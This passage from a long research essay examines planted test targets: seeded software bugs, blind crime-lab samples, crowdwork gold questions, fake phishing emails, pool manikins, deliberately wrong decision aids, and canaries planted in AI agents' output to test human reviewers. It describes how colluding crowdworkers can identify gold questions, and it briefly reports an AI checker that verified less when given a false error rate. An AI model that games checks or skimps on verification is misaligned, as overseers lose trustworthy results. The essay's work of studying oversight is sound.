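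The estimate depends on one assumption, which Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, states plainly: the planted bugs must be representative of the real ones. If testers have found s of the S planted bugs, they should then have found the same share of the real ones. Let N be the unknown number of real bugs and n the number found so far:

n/N = s/S, so N = nS/s.

Suppose testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 real ones. The estimate is 40 × 100/80 = 50 real bugs, 10 of them still hidden. Even if real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 2 to 18 hidden bugs.

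A bigger problem is that planted bugs may be easier to find. If the testers found 80% of the planted bugs but only half of the real ones, there were 80 real bugs to begin with and 40 are still hidden, four times the estimate. In general, the formula gives the true number multiplied by

(detection rate for real bugs) / (detection rate for planted bugs).

Here that is 80 × 0.5/0.8, which gives the mistaken 50. Correcting the estimate would require knowing the detection rate for real bugs, which would make planting bugs unnecessary. Estimates in practice are probably also too low, because people can only plant the kinds of mistake they think of. Airport screeners similarly have higher hit rates on fakes than in covert tests.

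Two testers who work independently can estimate the total number of bugs without planting any. If one finds 40 bugs, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the second tester has found 24/40, or 60%, of the first tester's bugs. If that is also the second tester's share of all the bugs, there are 30/0.6, or 50. This method avoids unrealistic fakes but tends to underestimate the total, because both testers find the obvious bugs and miss the obscure ones.

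Error seeding used this way only measures how well testing finds errors. To find out whether Weinberg was right about motivation, a company would have to seed errors in some programs and not others, then count the real bugs users reported later.

### Blind samples in crime laboratories

Accredited crime laboratories must take proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples with known contents. The analysts usually know they are being tested because the packaging and paperwork differ from those of ordinary evidence. In a 1977 national study in the United States, laboratories received both announced tests and blind samples that resembled routine work. They made more false positives and more false negatives on the blind samples, according to Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. If the two sets were equally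 difficult, this suggests that analysts worked more carefully when they knew about the test. A change only in their willingness to report a positive result would have raised one kind of error and lowered the other.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began sending blind samples through its own laboratory in September 2015. Its quality staff invent a suspect, prepare the evidence and submit it as if it came from a police officer. They aim to make test cases about 5% of each section's work. By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 cases. In 40 of these, a second firearms examiner checked a colleague's work without seeing the conclusions, but knew it was a check. The table shows the other 861.

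| Section | Test cases completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 |

Analysts recognised about 6% of the test cases, often from clues that had nothing to do with the analysis. Some forms were filled in more neatly than police officers would have done, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. One firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

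Houston deals with such artefacts by rewarding analysts who report them. An analyst who correctly identifies a test case and explains how they spotted it gets a Starbucks gift card, while one who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar. The explanations help the quality staff make better fakes. But Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme, and analysts who are looking for tests may not work as they usually do. They also don't report how many real cases analysts took for tests, so it is unclear how much of the 6% was lucky guessing.

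The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. In toxicology, 381 cases without an error are good evidence that the true error rate is no higher than about 0.8%, but the 25 firearms cases are too few to rule out a rate as high as 11%. The standard was also lenient in places. A case still counted as satisfactory when processing revealed no fingerprints on an object, as long as the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques.

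Firearms examiners could also avoid errors by answering "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 blind cases up to June 2021, again with no unsatisfactory results. Yet examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where it was known whether the bullets or casings came from the same gun. Some of the evidence may have been too poor for a firmer answer, but an error rate that ignores inconclusive answers still favors cautious examiners.

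Laboratories can measure false positives more easily than airports can. The Houston blood alcohol programme had submitted 317 blind cases by July 2018, and 89 of them contained no alcohol, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. Any report of alcohol in those 89 would have been a false positive.

The programme improved the laboratory's procedures, but it did not demonstrably improve its analysts' vigilance. In one test case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box that asked for fingerprint processing, and they analysed the drugs first, which made fingerprint processing impossible. The laboratory added a third person to check the box. In another, an analyst captured only parts of some text messages from a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions. An announced test of chemical analysis would probably not have revealed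 either weakness. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis that suggests blind testing can cut error rates by as much as 46%, but Houston's records can't confirm this because the laboratory started with no recorded errors, so its recorded error rate could not fall.

Test cases also have to stay out of real criminal records. Houston registered staff fingerprints under false names in the local police database. It presents the test cases as crimes such as burglary and car theft, because examiners search prints from those crimes only locally. Police officers who lend their names to test cases get a message about each one, so they don't reveal the test if an analyst calls. Most test samples cost little, but the blood tubes cost almost $29,000 in 2018. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

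### Crowdworkers who share the answers

Online crowdwork platforms split large jobs, such as labelling thousands of images, into small paid tasks for many workers. To check the workers, the employer mixes in catch trials, called gold questions. The set of gold questions, like a library of fake guns, is limited, so the employer has to show each one to many people.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a working attack that exploits this weakness. Workers install a browser plug-in that shares information about their questions through a server, and the system infers which questions are gold.

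An invented example shows why even a small group of workers can identify gold questions by sharing lists of the questions they received. Suppose 1,000 workers each answer 50 questions, including five drawn at random from a set of 50 gold questions. Each ordinary question goes to three workers, so that the employer can compare their answers, while each gold question goes to about 100. If 50 workers share their lists, a typical gold question will appear on five of them. No ordinary question can appear on more than three, so any question on four or more must be gold. On average, the group would identify about three-quarters of the gold questions with certainty, although no member could have identified any alone. The employer could counter this by making more gold questions, but someone would have to establish the right answer to each one.

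When Checco and colleagues tested their system with data from a popular platform, workers spent more time on the flagged gold questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of the work rose. But the employer already knows the answers to the gold questions, so better work on those is of no use. Workers who installed such a tool to save time might also be less conscientious than those in the experiment. In either case, the score on gold questions would overstate the quality of their other answers. The gold questions served only to measure the workers, and the experiment does not show whether knowing that some answers will be checked makes people work more carefully.

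### Fake phishing emails

Some of the largest field experiments with injected events involve phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Many companies send their own staff harmless imitations. An employee who falls for one usually sees a web page that explains the mistake and gives advice, a method the industry calls embedded training.

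For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months (the paper's introduction gives 14,773). The company randomly assigned employees to two groups and showed a training page only to those in one group who fell for a fake.

The training page seemed to do harm. Employees who could see it clicked on 3,593 fake emails, compared with 3,087 in the other group. They also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 compared with 2,155). As a share of the emails sent, the difference is about one percentage point.

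Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe. The counts fit this explanation, since 76% of clicks in the training group led to a dangerous action, compared with 70% in the other group. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so the explanation remains uncertain.

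A later and larger experiment found a small benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of fake phishing in 2023 among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who were sent one fake email a month. Four groups saw different kinds of training when they clicked, and the control group saw only an error message, as if the page did not exist. Averaged across the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12.0% of the trained groups. The difference of 1.7 points was statistically significant but has little practical value. If an attacker sent an email of average difficulty to 20 employees, training would lower the chance that at least one would click from about 95% to 92%.

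The choice of email affected clicks far more than the training did. About 31% of employees clicked on a fake notice about holiday policy, but fewer than 2% clicked on one about an Outlook password. A company that sent the holiday notice in January and the password notice in December could report that clicks had fallen by 94%, even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues therefore distrust earlier studies that measured improvement over time without a control group.

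More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the training sessions. Among employees who received interactive lessons, those who finished one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake than those who finished none. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who abandoned it. However, interactive lessons require an answer to every question and fewer people finished them, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

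Retraining people with poor records, as airports do with screeners, has not looked promising either. Ho and colleagues describe a study in which employees who had failed at least five fakes in two years had to take an intensive course. Over the next five fakes, they still failed more often than their coworkers. But the study had no similar group that skipped the course, so the course may still have had an effect.

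In both experiments, everyone received fake emails, and the groups differed only in what happened after a click. The results therefore show the effect of adding feedback, but not whether the fakes themselves made people more careful. That effect was tiny or harmful, whereas Wilkinson's laboratory listeners detected far more signals only when feedback accompanied the artificial ones. One likely reason is that the employees got feedback far less often. Wilkinson's listeners got it 40 times an hour, while an employee got at most one message a month, and only after a mistake, so someone who correctly ignored a fake got no feedback.

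A field experiment at a Dutch ministry comes closer to testing injection itself. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, gave more than 10,000 employees information about phishing, experience of a simulated attack, or both, and compared the effects. Information and experience each substantially reduced the share of employees who later gave away their password, and the combination worked no better than either alone.

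The benefit of embedded phishing training may come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain's team, examined which parts of the training produce its effect. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training slightly reduced later failures, but people did just as well if they only received an email warning of consequences for failing again. If a reminder is enough, a company could get much the same benefit by sending one occasionally, without deceiving anyone.

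Warnings on the emails had a much larger effect. In the 15-month experiment, a random third of employees saw a short notice above each fake saying that it looked suspicious, another third saw a more detailed notice, and the rest saw none. Employees without a notice clicked on 3,964 fakes, those with the short one on 1,427 and those with the detailed one on 1,289. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the company put the notices only on its own fakes. Some employees may have learned that a notice meant a test, which would make it a giveaway like the odd pixels around a fake gun.

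All these experiments judged employees by their response to further fakes. The company in the 15-month experiment also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. In the last five months they made 918 reports of real phishing emails, which helped to identify 252 large campaigns. People who regularly received fakes therefore also caught real attacks, but the company did not compare them with employees who received none, so it is unclear whether the fakes helped.

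A workplace can reduce the staff time spent on false alarms by having software sort reports first. According to the same records, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not the company's own fakes, and about half were harmless. The software left only 689 for a person to decide, or about one and a half a day.

The fakes occasionally caused trouble. The company cancelled a planned ninth email, which imitated a fraudulent request from its chief executive, after it confused staff.

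### Dummies in swimming pools

Lifeguards watch for an event even rarer than a phishing email, and pool operators test them with manikins. In the summer of 2001, the lifeguard training company Jeff Ellis and Associates ran about 500 tests at more than 90 American pools. Testers put a manikin underwater and timed how long the lifeguards took to notice it. The average was 1 minute 14 seconds. Lifeguards saw the manikin within ten seconds, the company's standard, in only 9% of tests, and took more than three minutes in 14%.

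These figures deserve some caution because Poseidon Technologies, which sold automatic drowning detection systems and stood to gain from poor results, paid for the tests, and no peer-reviewed journal published them. Water Safety Guy's *Lifeguard Red-Shirt Drills Can Give False Results* adds that nobody had told the lifeguards what the manikins were. Some may have noticed a shape on the bottom without realising they were supposed to react. The tests measured detection, however imperfectly, but not whether lifeguards improved afterwards.

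Schwebel, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Simulated Drowning Audits on Lifeguard Surveillance and Swimmer Risk-Taking*, looked for such an improvement at 14 pools in Birmingham, Alabama. A supervisor arrived unannounced, dropped a dummy into the water and told the lifeguards to rescue it as if it were a real person. The lifeguards did not have to spot the dummy themselves, so the exercise tested their rescue skills rather than their vigilance. The supervisor gave them immediate feedback and posted the results for every lifeguard at the pool to see.

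Unlike the phishing researchers, who measured people's responses to another fake, Schwebel and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work. Students in swimwear quietly watched the lifeguards and found them looking at their assigned part of the pool in 84% of checks before the exercise, 93% about three days after it and 95% about a month after it. Swimmers also took fewer risks, such as diving into shallow water, perhaps because they noticed that someone was watching.

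The result is encouraging, but there were no comparison pools without the exercise, so the lifeguards may have improved as the summer went on. Their scanning rate did not change. Lifeguards can also look in the right direction and still fail to see a drowning swimmer. In the 2001 tests, videos showed lifeguards who missed the manikin while using standard scanning techniques.

If the exercise did help, it can't have worked by making drownings seem common, because each exercise empties the pool and managers can't run many. Like the officers' visits at Fort Bliss, it combined supervision with feedback, and the lifeguards discussed the results among themselves for days. Unannounced visits by a manager without a dummy might have the same benefit, but the study did not test that.

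## Deliberate machine failures, trust and workload, 2008 to 2026

If an employer makes a decision aid (software that suggests a diagnosis, a value or an action) give a wrong answer on purpose, anyone who catches the error has reason to think less of the aid. A lifeguard who finds a dummy in the pool, or a screener who finds a fake bomb, has no such reason to think less of the pool's equipment or the scanner.

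If an aid is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the employer plants errors in another 2%, users who notice every error see the aid fail in 2.5% of cases, five times its true error rate. If they believe all the failures are genuine, they will probably check the aid's output more carefully, as the employer intends. But they may also reject good advice or stop using the aid.

Fake targets can also affect trust in a machine that judges the targets itself. For example, the fake alarms that accompanied fake bombs on the CTX 5000 scanner made its alarms look more accurate than they were.

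### Failures during training

Much of the evidence comes from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which had people supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system runs by itself until something breaks. An aid then normally raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each stay visible for ten seconds. They must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, so checking competes with other work.

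Operators who rely too much on such an aid can accept a wrong diagnosis or miss a fault when the aid raises no alarm. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly. People who checked less were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. The researchers concluded that experiencing failures in training could reduce this risk but might not remove it.

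In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested missed alarms. They warned all participants (23 engineering students after one exclusion) that the diagnostic aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter afterwards told this group how many faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally misdiagnosed one.

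At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the work as the second had learned from training. The groups were so small that 18% was only two people.

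The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them accepted its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey's group that found the reverse. People who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Users seem to learn which function of the aid fails and to go on trusting the others.

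A 2016 experiment suggests that this kind of learning can be dangerous. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system that worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or failed to detect them. A week later, they encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. A plausible explanation is that every diagnosis they saw in training had been right, so they had learned to distrust the system only when it reported no fault. The types of training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

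An employer who plants failures would therefore need to plant every kind that matters, but missed alarms are hard to fake in live work. Someone has to either invent a fault that the aid does not report or hold back the alarm for a real one, which is much riskier than changing a word in a report.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and states that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people still accepted wrong advice after experiencing failures.

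All three experiments placed the failures in training, so they do not show the effect of continuing to plant them during real work. Participants also had no reason to doubt that the failures were genuine. In a live programme, a message would normally reveal each planted error after the user responded, and a user who knows an error was fake has less reason to distrust the aid.

### A single failure during the work

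In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) came closer to live injection. They gave 88 engineering students a similar simulation and aid, and warned them always to check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it made a final error. Students who followed a wrong diagnosis could discover the mistake because the alarm stayed red after the repair.

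The table shows how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the early error had prevented at most one acceptance, so the experiment gives little evidence that the benefit lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with only 11 acceptances in total, they could easily have missed a real effect.

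An early error affected trust and checking for longer than the error counts suggest. In the longer sessions, students who had encountered an early error trusted the aid less. Their trust recovered slowly over the next hour or so but did not reach the other group's level before the final error. They looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to check each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students without an early error, and this difference persisted throughout the two hours. This is encouraging for employers who want to sustain checking, although 92% left little room for improvement.

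People can check more and still miss the error. Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it, so they would have looked like careful checkers in a click log. Four of the five seemed to have looked at the information without taking it in.

### Three wrong AI suggestions at the start

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with office work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and had to accept the value or mark it as wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled every error.

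The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then judged the same seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a correct one.

The early errors had no meaningful effect on accuracy in the last seven tables, or on how often workers accepted wrong values. Workers who had seen three errors rejected correct values slightly more often, but Beck and colleagues consider this difference minor and possibly due to chance. The version of *Bias in the Loop* in the Harvard Data Science Review reports the same null result. The experiment detected a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two other groups (68% and 66%), so any effect of the early errors on accuracy was probably small.

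The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias. It also says that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour, but the experiment found no such effect.

Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either had firm opinions about AI beforehand or judged each value afresh. The design also made it hard for the three early errors to affect later work. The researchers describe no feedback after each answer, so a worker who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become more careful. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Because four of the last seven values were wrong, even workers who had started with three correct ones soon saw many errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about an aid that is nearly always right.

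### Why feedback matters

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback directly. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

With feedback on the correct answers, people accepted advice from consistently helpful assistants 67% of the time and from consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong. An error that nobody points out may do little to correct excessive trust. Planted errors have an advantage because the employer can point them out immediately.

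Even with feedback, people's distrust did not fully protect them. In the first experiment, participants had felt confident about the first four questions. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, it persuaded them 61% of the time. Planted errors that people catch easily may likewise do little to protect them in cases where they need help.

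### Excessive trust or rejected advice

Planted failures could correct excessive trust, or they could lead people to reject good advice. The Berlin experiments support the first possibility, but they mainly measured how much people checked and whether they accepted wrong diagnoses or overlooked faults. They did not report how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so they do not rule out the second.

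Research gives good reason to worry that people will reject good advice. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it performed better than humans. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tested simulated AI assistants, links low trust to the rejection of good advice. In the emissions experiment, workers with negative attitudes to AI rejected correct values more often than those with positive attitudes.

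Those sceptical workers were still more accurate overall, because most of the values they judged were wrong. The same scepticism would make them less accurate with a reliable aid. Suppose distrust makes people catch an extra 10% of wrong values but also reject an extra 5% of correct ones. Among 700 values with the same proportion of errors as in the experiment, they would catch 40 more errors and wrongly reject 15 more correct values. Among 2,000 values from an aid that is wrong 0.5% of the time, they would catch one more error and wrongly reject about 100 more correct values.

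The first experiment by Jones and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the benefit and harm of earlier errors. On the last question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. When it was wrong, 96% of people accepted its answer if it had been right four times before, compared with 71% if it had been right only twice. When it was right, the published percentages imply that acceptance fell from about 94% to 87%. The earlier errors therefore seem to have reduced acceptance of bad advice more than acceptance of good advice. But each figure comes from only 16 to 24 people, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Results from an assistant that is wrong half the time are also a poor guide to the effects of a few planted errors.

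Whether planting helps depends heavily on how much people trusted the aid to begin with. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model that makes this clear. If a draft contains an error, the time needed to find it is κ minutes on average, and each further minute of searching is equally likely to succeed. Repairing the error takes R minutes, while missing it costs c minutes later. Someone who believes that a share q of drafts contain an error, and has already checked for V minutes, should continue as long as another minute saves more than a minute on average:

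(q/κ) e^(−V/κ) (c − R) > 1.

Solving for the point at which checking stops being worthwhile gives

V = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ),

or zero if that is negative. With Lijo's example values (κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600), nobody should check drafts if fewer than about 0.85% contain an error.

Suppose two users both believe that their aid is wrong 0.5% of the time, so they check nothing. One is right, but the other's aid is wrong 5% of the time. Planted errors convince both that the rate is 2.5%, so they start checking each draft for 5.4 minutes, long enough to catch about two-thirds of the errors.

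| Aid's true error rate | Checking time per 1,000 drafts | Real errors caught | Overall effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90 hours | 3.3 of 5 | 58 hours lost |
| 5% | 90 hours | 33 of 50 | 235 hours saved |

Planted errors save a lot of time for a user who trusted the aid too much, but the same errors waste time for a user who trusted it correctly. The calculation leaves out the time spent planting and removing errors, and any good advice that users reject. An employer would first have to measure the aid's true error rate and how much users check its output, because planting errors makes sense only if users check too little.

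### Time and mental workload

In the Berlin simulation, students who had experienced missed alarms in training clicked on gauges and graphs about 19 times a minute when nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14 times for the others. Bahner and colleagues did not measure how tiring the students found this. Students who had experienced an early wrong diagnosis checked more information before accepting or rejecting later ones, but took no longer to decide. The difference in information checked was only about five percentage points, so any extra time may have been too short to detect.

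In another experiment, people with an automated aid performed better and reported a lower workload than people who controlled the system by hand. Planted failures may undo some of that reduction in workload if they make people check everything again. The review of automation bias also reports that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. An operator with several tasks may therefore have to neglect one of them to check the aid more.

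Responding to an error takes effort too. In the emissions experiment, half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong and accepted more errors than the other half. A programme that requires a full correction for every planted error could therefore discourage people from reporting errors, including real ones. Letting them report an error with a single button would avoid this, and a second person could make the correction.

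The emissions experiment gives no estimate of how planted errors affect working time. Workers averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but these averages combine workers who started with correct values and those who started with wrong ones. The task also lasted less than ten minutes, too short to show whether people tire of checking. Beck and colleagues suggest placing manipulated items throughout a task to see whether workers detect them. They have not tried this, but it would be closer to a live programme.

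### Telling people how many errors are planted

An employer could protect users' trust in an aid, without removing their reason to check it, by telling them what share of its output contains planted errors. A user who knows that 2% of cases contain a planted error, and finds that 2.5% are wrong, can work out that the aid itself fails in only 0.5%. That figure matters when the user decides whether to keep using the aid, or whether to follow its advice in an emergency with no time to check. For ordinary checking, the user should still expect 2.5% of the output to be wrong, because the user can't tell beforehand which errors are planted.

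People may confuse the two figures. Someone who hears that most of the errors are fake might conclude that checking is only a test, and so check less. The employer would also have to vary the number of planted errors at random and disclose only the long-run average, so that nobody could relax after finding the day's last one.

Participants in the decision-aid experiments described here were never told how many errors were deliberate. The Berlin students received a general warning that the aid could fail, but most of those who had never seen it fail still overlooked the first missed alarm. Telling people the exact number of deliberate errors might work better.

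The closest test of stating an exact error rate used an AI system as the checker. Lijo had it compare AI-written briefs with company filings and gave it an error rate for the briefs. When the stated rate was accurate, the AI checked more as the rate rose, though it switched abruptly from checking little to checking nearly everything. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. People may respond less sharply to a stated rate, particularly if their own experience with the aid contradicts it.

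## Planting errors in human review of AI output, 2019 to 2026

People who check the output of a very reliable AI system may hardly ever see it fail. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school warns that people are bad at finding one error in a million, or even one in 10,000, however expensive that error is. Someone who checks 200 items a day would see a real error about every 50 working days if one item in 10,000 were wrong, and about once in 20 years if one in a million were. If their employer planted errors in 2% of the items, they would see about four planted errors a day.

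A regulator, a group of researchers and a consultant to banks have each suggested some form of planting errors in AI output for human reviewers to catch. They have different aims, so a scheme that suits one may not suit the others.

### Mystery shopping for reviewers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, came to the idea through a legal question. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set strict conditions for decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. The conditions did not apply if a person made the decision with a computer's help. In *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 post for the regulator's blog, Binns and Gallo warned that rubber-stamping the computer's recommendation would not count as human involvement. Reviewers needed real influence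 on the decision, with the authority and competence to overrule the computer.

An employer needs a way to tell whether its reviewers do more than approve. The ICO's draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, dated 14 February 2020, suggested "mystery shopping", a term from retail, where companies send testers into their own shops disguised as customers. In the ICO's version, the employer periodically supplies deliberately misleading data, in cases where the reviewer should disagree with the AI. This was one of several example controls, and ICO (2020) asked organisations for their views on the whole list in a consultation that closed on 1 May.

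A handful of planted errors can show whether a reviewer is looking at cases at all, which ordinary records cannot. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 0.5% of cases. A perfect reviewer would override about one recommendation in 200, and would have a 37% chance of getting through 200 cases with nothing to override. A reviewer who approved everything without looking could have the same record. If four of the 200 cases were planted errors, the second reviewer would catch none, whereas a reviewer who catches 80% of such errors would miss all four only about once in 600 tests. Measuring how well someone reviews takes far more planted cases.

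Mystery shopping changes the data that goes into the AI system. For example, an employer could invent a whole loan applicant whose payslip shows half the income stated on the form. This resembles a CTI, the stored image of a complete bag with a threat in it, whereas a mistake written into the AI's answer about a real applicant resembles an FTI. A wrong decision about an invented applicant can't deny a real person a loan, and the employer knows the right answer from the start. But someone has to make up a believable file, and the AI may detect the discrepancy and recommend the right decision, in which case the reviewer has no error to catch.

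The ICO recognised that a bad result might not be the reviewer's fault. Besides retraining, its draft suggested checking whether reviewers had to make too many decisions in too little time, adding warnings to the AI system, and looking again at decisions already made. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the AI.

The advice survives in a weaker and rather confused form. The ICO's audit toolkit page *Human review* lists mystery shopping under "options to consider", separate from the ways to meet the regulator's expectations. The ICO tells employers to provide the misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this would test only reviewers who had just shown they were willing to disagree. It is fairly clear from the 2020 wording that this is a drafting slip.

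Parliament has since changed the law behind the advice. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, organisations may now automate significant decisions in more circumstances if they put safeguards in place. The ICO consulted on new guidance from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the law firm Edwin Coe expects the final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*). Whether a decision counts as automated still depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved, so employers still need to know what their reviewers do. But a company that discovers its reviewers are rubber-stamping can now more easily declare the decisions automated and add the safeguards. The new law may therefore give companies less reason to test their reviewers.

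In government research that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its output, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and cover only how much organisations check. Planting errors in the output would test whether reviewers catch them.

### Canaries in the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as searching for information, editing files and running other programs, with little human direction. Its user often has to approve individual steps, and may have to read long logs to understand them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who keep approving steps stop paying close attention to them, and that people lose the skill needed to judge a task when they no longer do it themselves.

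Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including canaries, which are known errors that the employer plants in the agent's output. They regard a missed canary as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has degraded, and suggest that the employer respond with a break, a change of task or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues see a gap in current rules that canaries, or planted errors, might help to fill. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In their summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or disregard it. The researchers complain that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision. Canaries would at least show an employer whether a particular group of reviewers was managing it.

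They support their claim about missed canaries with two airport studies, by Hofer and Schwaninger in 2005 and by Buser and colleagues in 2025. Both studies examined whether TIP scores collected over weeks, months or years could distinguish better screeners from worse ones. The proposal may still be a good one, but neither study tested whether a missed fake shows that a screener's judgement has got worse, and neither involved AI output.

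One missed canary is weak evidence that a reviewer is tired. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of canaries when alert and 60% when tired, and is tired a fifth of the time. After one miss, the chance that they are tired rises from 20% to 33%. After two in a row, it is 50%. With four canaries a day, even a reviewer who was always alert would miss at least one on 59% of days. An employer could reasonably offer a ten-minute break on this evidence, but should want much more before sending anyone for retraining.

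Canaries may be more useful for interpreting other records. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent. If disagreement becomes rarer, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have given up. Reviewers who still catch as many canaries as before have probably not given up, as long as the canaries have not become easier to catch.

In an appendix, the researchers classify canaries as an indirect remedy, because a canary detects a problem that something else, such as retraining, has to solve. They claim less for canaries than TSA does for TIP, and do not argue that seeing planted errors keeps reviewers alert. Their proposal therefore depends on breaks and retraining helping. The phishing experiments give little reason to expect much from retraining, though breaks worked well for the National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss.

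Mitchell and colleagues warn that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the results to judge people's performance. They also warn that canaries are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The Italian airport guards who pressed the button for nearly every bottle show how quickly this can happen. A reviewer of AI output could do the same by flagging every sentence that looks slightly odd. The researchers propose removing targets that discourage careful checking and rewarding good oversight instead, but an employer that used canary scores to decide who deserved the reward would recreate the problem. They say more work is needed on how to handle these trade-offs.

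### Advice to banks

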